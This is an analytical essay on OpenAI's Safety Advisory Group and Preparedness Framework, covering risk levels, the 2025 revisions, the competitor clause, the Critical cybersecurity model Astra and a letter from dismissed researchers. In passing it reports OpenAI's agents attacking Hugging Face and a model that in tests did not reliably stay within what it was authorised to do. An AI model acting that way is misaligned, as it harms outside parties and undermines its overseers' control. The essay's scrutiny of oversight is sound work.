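Meta responded to the CrowdTangle recommendation but called it complete after refusing one of its main conditions. A duty to reply should therefore require an AI company to accept or refuse each part of a recommendation separately and give a reason for every refusal. The board, not the company, should then decide whether the work is complete. For advice about a release, the company should also have to reply before the model goes out, because nobody could reverse the decision 60 days later.

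## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and rules the company can rewrite

When Meta changed its content policies in 2025, the Oversight Board could still judge the new ones against human rights norms. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no such outside standard. Its members are senior OpenAI staff who advise on whether new models are safe enough to develop and release. They work from the company's Preparedness Framework, a written policy on severe risks that is more specific than most boards' principles. But the chief executive chooses the group's members, can reject their advice and decides on changes to the framework, unless the company's directors step in.

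### From test results to a recommendation

The framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025 tracks three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two levels. A model with *High* capability could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with *Critical* capability could create a new kind of threat. In biology, for example, a High model could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, while a Critical model could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous weapon.

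Suppose OpenAI has a new model that is unusually good at breaking into computers. Staff run automated tests and compare the results with preset scores that suggest the model may have reached a level. They send the results to the group in a *Capabilities Report*. The group can conclude that the model has reached the level or that it hasn't, or ask for a closer study, for example by human experts. The group also considers how reliable the tests were and any other evidence, so the scores alone don't settle the question.

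If the model is rated High, the group also reviews a *Safeguards Report*, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. The group can ask for more tests of the safeguards, or it can recommend release, a more limited release or stronger safeguards. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

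The Safety Advisory Group makes few decisions alone, although OpenAI (2025) has described it as providing "structured oversight and decision making". It approves the company's accounts of how each kind of harm might happen and decides whether the framework covers a borderline model. Its advice on release goes to the chief executive or a delegate, who can "approve or reject" it. The chief executive can also decide without the group. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version, ruled out any power for the group to "filibuster".

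Members serve one-year terms, and the chair makes any final decision the group needs. Giving the chair the final say protects the group from the discursive dilemma, in which a majority's answers contradict one another. But the group is then only as consistent as its chair, and OpenAI expects the chair to rotate.

The framework asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. OpenAI has openly written a preference for mild advice into the group's remit. This makes the advice harder to interpret, although it isn't drift. If the group recommends a small change, that could mean its members think the danger is small, or that they think they shouldn't ask for more.

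### Who can stop a release

If the chief executive releases the hacking model against the group's advice, only the directors can stop him. Their Safety and Security Committee oversees his decisions and, together with the full board, can delay a release. Under the framework, the directors can also reverse his decisions or order a different course of action.

In May 2024 Gizmodo reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, would lead the committee with other directors, so he would have helped to oversee his own decisions. The committee's first task was to spend 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI made it independent that September.

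Directors can stop something only if they know about it. In 2023 OpenAI promised to send them a monthly report and the documents they needed without being asked. The group's chair also had to send each case to the directors and the chief executive at the same time. The 2025 version of the framework promises the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it demand reports. Directors may still receive the group's objections automatically, but the framework no longer guarantees it.

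### What changed in April 2025

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks with formal levels | Cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, model autonomy | Cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, AI self-improvement |
| Condition for release | Risk of "medium" or lower once safeguards are in place | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a High model |
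| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the evaluations | Outside testers take part if OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and they are available |
| Emergency drills | At least one a year recommended | A lower priority, with continuous testing instead |
| Choice of the group's members | Chief executive, after consulting the directors | Chief executive |
| Less careful competitors | No provision | OpenAI may lower its own requirements, under conditions |

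In May 2024 OpenAI repeated its promise not to release a model above "medium" risk until safeguards brought the risk back down. Less than a year later it removed the "low" and "medium" levels, saying they had played no operational part in its work. This is an odd reason, since the rule for releasing models depended on the "medium" level.

OpenAI's better argument for changing the rule was that its old way of measuring the remaining risk was flawed. Staff used to repeat the capability tests on a model with its safeguards switched on. A model that refuses dangerous requests would appear safe on such a test even if an attacker could easily get around the refusals. A Safeguards Report directly assesses whether the safeguards would hold. The group now has better evidence but a vaguer standard, because OpenAI doesn't put a number on "sufficiently minimize".

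The 2025 version made some risk thresholds stricter and others looser. In 2023, a model was Critical in cybersecurity only if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", or carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets by itself. The 2025 version replaced "all software projects" with many well-defended critical systems, so a model can reach Critical sooner. In biology, a model that let anyone make a known weapon used to be Critical but would now be High, which lets development continue. A model that could copy itself and survive without human help also used to be Critical. OpenAI now treats that ability as a subject for research, to be upgraded if the evidence justifies it.

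thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a blogger's review of the 2023 version, argued that thresholds must allow for other people getting more out of a model than its testers could. The 2025 version does treat test results as a minimum estimate. But in 2023 OpenAI promised to run its tests on versions of a model specially trained for misuse, and in 2025 it mentioned such training mainly for models whose weights, the numbers that make up the model, it plans to release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained publicly that the company had cut back this testing without listing the change.

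The third test of coherence requires a list of changes, and OpenAI published one with twelve entries. In it, the company admits, for example, that drills have become a lower priority, but doesn't mention that the directors lost their monthly report and their say in choosing the group. Outsiders can find these omitted changes only by comparing the two versions line by line.

### Persuasion

OpenAI's 2023 framework defined a model as Critical in persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI took persuasion seriously enough to make it the subject of the framework's first worked example, in which the Safety Advisory Group holds back a model until safeguards reduce its persuasion risk from "high" to "medium".

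The 2025 version dropped the persuasion category (Fortune, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The framework adds that persuasion doesn't meet its definition of severe harm and often needs society-wide solutions. One new criterion is that a harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Critics could reply that voters can't easily undo a manipulated election. But OpenAI has a point that laboratory tests may reveal little about an influence campaign, which depends on who runs it and how.

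Suppose the group had reviewed the same highly persuasive model in March and again in May 2025. Its rules would have required it to recommend holding the model back in March, but would have given it no reason to do so in May. The group could therefore have reversed its advice while following the rules in force each time.

The group can object to such changes, because it reviews proposed amendments to the framework and makes a recommendation. OpenAI hasn't published the group's recommendation on the persuasion change. The members might have changed their minds, supported the change all along, or opposed it and lost. Only in the first case would the group's own policy have changed.

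OpenAI partly restored persuasion to its safety policies in May 2026, when it had to meet new legal requirements. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second policy written for California's AI law and the EU's code of practice, includes "harmful manipulation", but OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and sets no levels for it. The framework also covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

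OpenAI also has to explain changes to the legal policy more fully than changes to the Preparedness Framework. It has promised to present significant changes to the legal policy to the Safety and Security Committee and to publish them, with reasons, within 30 days. The Preparedness Framework contains no such deadline, although OpenAI (2026) said it was still the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Having two policies makes the rules harder to follow. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) still listed persuasion among the Preparedness Framework's categories, 16 months after OpenAI had removed it.

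### When a competitor is less careful

The most disputed addition in 2025 lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other company.

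Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 per cent of attempts to misuse a model, and a competitor releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 60 per cent. OpenAI could argue that attackers will use the competitor's model anyway, and weaken its own safeguards until they stop only 70 per cent. If another company then releases a model that stops only 30 per cent, OpenAI could drop to 40. It would have followed its published rule both times, but the strength of its safeguards would have depended on the least careful company in the industry.

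The clause still makes OpenAI's policy more coherent than saying nothing about competitors would. OpenAI stated in advance when a competitor's conduct would matter, whereas the invented board's published principle didn't mention competitors. Outsiders can also check whether OpenAI announces each adjustment.

A second provision is harder to check because it doesn't require any announcement. Whenever the group judges a model's safeguards, it must consider the risk that other companies' models already pose. A competitor's carelessness could therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards without OpenAI invoking the first provision.

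OpenAI has since argued for rules that would apply to all developers. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (December 2026), the company pointed out that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. It proposed that every developer prove its safeguards adequate at a series of agreed thresholds, but didn't define the first threshold. If governments or companies adopted such rules, the Safety Advisory Group would have a standard that OpenAI couldn't rewrite alone.

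### Whether the framework guarantees anything

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues made the strongest criticism of the framework in a 2025 paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They sorted the framework's provisions by whether they demand, encourage, allow or discourage an action, and checked how much of a large catalogue of AI risks it covers. They concluded that the framework calls for OpenAI to evaluate only a small minority of those risks and allows the chief executive to release very dangerous systems.

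Under the framework, models rated High "must" have adequate safeguards before release, but the chief executive decides whether the safeguards are adequate and can reject the group's view that they aren't. The directors can reverse his decision but don't have to, so in that sense the title is right. The objection that the framework covers too little is weaker, because OpenAI wrote it for catastrophes and has other policies for lesser harms.

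A policy without guarantees can still restrain a company by making departures from it visible. California's law also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it. OpenAI's framework under that law is its legal policy of May 2026, which gives the Safety Advisory Group a smaller role. In it, OpenAI commits to writing a justification for accepting each model's risks, "informed by" the advice of the group and outside experts "as available and appropriate".

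Other companies can rewrite their rules too. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Google DeepMind's councils looked somewhat stronger on paper than OpenAI's group. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company said that bodies such as its AGI Safety Council would review and approve its response when a model came close to a dangerous level. But the phrase "such as" left Google free to choose which body would do so, and its councils are as internal as OpenAI's group.

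### The first Critical model

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in its unreleased model Astra. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) reports that the company strengthened its security and paused work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. Altman, the chief executive, added that he wanted to make the model generally available. As with OpenAI's well-being council, the advisers knew what he wanted before the assessment was complete.

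In 2025, when OpenAI's models became good at biology, the company took precautions before it was certain that they had reached the High level. Help Net Security notes that it followed the same approach with Astra. The legal policy describes this as the company's practice, under which OpenAI may act as though a model has crossed a threshold if it can't rule that out. This is some of the best public evidence of coherence in the process, because OpenAI stated a principle and applied it to two different dangers. It isn't clear how much of the credit belongs to the Safety Advisory Group.

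OpenAI's later actions are harder to reconcile with the rule on Critical models. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI should "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The framework describes the High standard at length but contains no Critical one. OpenAI paused only some of its work on Astra. The company may have thought that its new security requirements were the missing standard and that it could continue any work that met them, but outsiders can't check this against the framework.

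OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI did so because its models were reaching thresholds it had mostly written in 2023. The company presented the rewrite as part of a general tightening of its standards, not only a response to its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

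On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first Critical model in cybersecurity. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later and restricted access to its most advanced hacking abilities. The Safety Advisory Group therefore had to advise on the most dangerous model OpenAI had ever assessed while the company was replacing the rules for assessing it. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to document a structured argument for safety before they continue training their most advanced models. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a formal practice.

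OpenAI had announced more than a year earlier that it expected to make changes when a model reached this point, and the measures it described in August and September were stricter than before. Still, changing a rule just as a model reaches it can look like adjusting the rule to suit the model. The new framework will make this easier to judge. If its rules would have allowed OpenAI to release Astra with weaker safeguards than it had in September, the company will have loosened its policy after the fact.

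That September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. The framework gives the group grounds for recommending such a delay, since a Safeguards Report can depend on showing that a model reliably follows instructions. But the group could also have recommended release and been overruled by more cautious managers.

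### "May be reviewed"

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes how the company now assesses models at three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. OpenAI adds that its determinations "may be reviewed with our Safety Advisory Group" and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee.

This sounds weaker than the 2025 framework, under which the group receives the results for every covered model and advises on every covered release. If "may" means that managers can now choose which releases the group sees, the group has lost control of its agenda. It would be like the invented board when the company called a new model a "minor update" and skipped the review.

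There are more innocent explanations. OpenAI now makes many more determinations than it did in 2025, including some during research, so the group might still review releases as before and only some of the other determinations. The same "may" seems to apply to the committee's oversight, and the company probably didn't mean that its directors' oversight had become optional. The sentence appears in a blog post, which doesn't amend the framework. The chief executive could always decide without the group, so the group's formal power can hardly have fallen.

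The wording therefore doesn't establish that the group's role has changed. It would if the rewritten framework used it in place of the duty to review every covered release, and OpenAI should then explain the change to readers. Until then, the company could clear up the doubt by stating whether the group reviewed Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra before the decisions on them.

### A letter from three dismissed researchers

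In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. A week later, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the Safety Advisory Group, the Safety and Security Committee and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked that OpenAI keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company, avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

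The dispute seems to concern confidential information. The three deny leaking material to The Information, a technology news site. Korbak had worked with outside investigators on the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping models easy to monitor. Both say they followed company policy at the time, and Balesni says he checked with his managers. Wang says she had already asked the company to remove her access to an executive's account when she accidentally opened a sensitive email there. She says she reported it within minutes. The three also say nobody at OpenAI ever raised with them an allegation now circulating about a memo to the directors.

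A company can have good reason to dismiss people who mishandle confidential information, and the letter, which gives only one side, can't show whether OpenAI had such a reason. But one of its complaints bears directly on whether OpenAI's policy was coherent. The researchers write that the rules on outside contacts were "being developed in real time" and that conduct OpenAI considered normal one month became grounds for dismissal the next. If so, the company changed a policy without announcing it and then enforced the new version.

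OpenAI has since acted on the first request. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on 16 November, names four outside organisations that will assess its models and safeguards from within the company. One is METR, an evaluation group, and the three had feared that its work with OpenAI would end.

The letter doesn't claim that anyone has put pressure on the Safety Advisory Group. But the group's members are OpenAI employees, so they could lose their jobs as well as their seats. Axon's board members had other careers and gave up at most a modest fee by resigning. The Safety Advisory Group also depends on reports written by other staff. If researchers become afraid to record bad news, the group could apply its principles perfectly and still give the wrong advice.

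### What outsiders can know

OpenAI keeps a record of the reports the group receives and of the group's decisions and reasons. Employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive material. They could therefore notice if the group treated two similar models differently, and point it out if they felt free to do so.

The public gets much less information. OpenAI has long published *system cards*, which report its models' risks and test results and have sometimes included the level the group assigned. Under the framework, the company also commits to publishing its reasons for releasing a major model, but it doesn't commit to publishing the group's recommendation or disclosing that the chief executive rejected it.

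OpenAI could publish the same system cards whether the Safety Advisory Group approved three models or objected to all three and the chief executive overruled it each time. A reader could use the cards to judge whether the company's decisions were consistent, but would learn nothing about the group's advice. The Oversight Board's inconsistencies were visible because it published its reasons, whereas here outsiders see OpenAI's reasons, not the group's.

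The missing record also limits what outsiders can conclude about drift. The group might have become milder since 2023, or it might have asked for every precaution that OpenAI took over Astra. Outsiders could tell which if OpenAI published a short note on each major release, giving the level the group assigned, what it recommended and whether the chief executive accepted it. OpenAI could leave out technical details that would help an attacker. The embedded assessors might be able to check these notes against the internal record, but OpenAI has asked them to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring, not its advisers.
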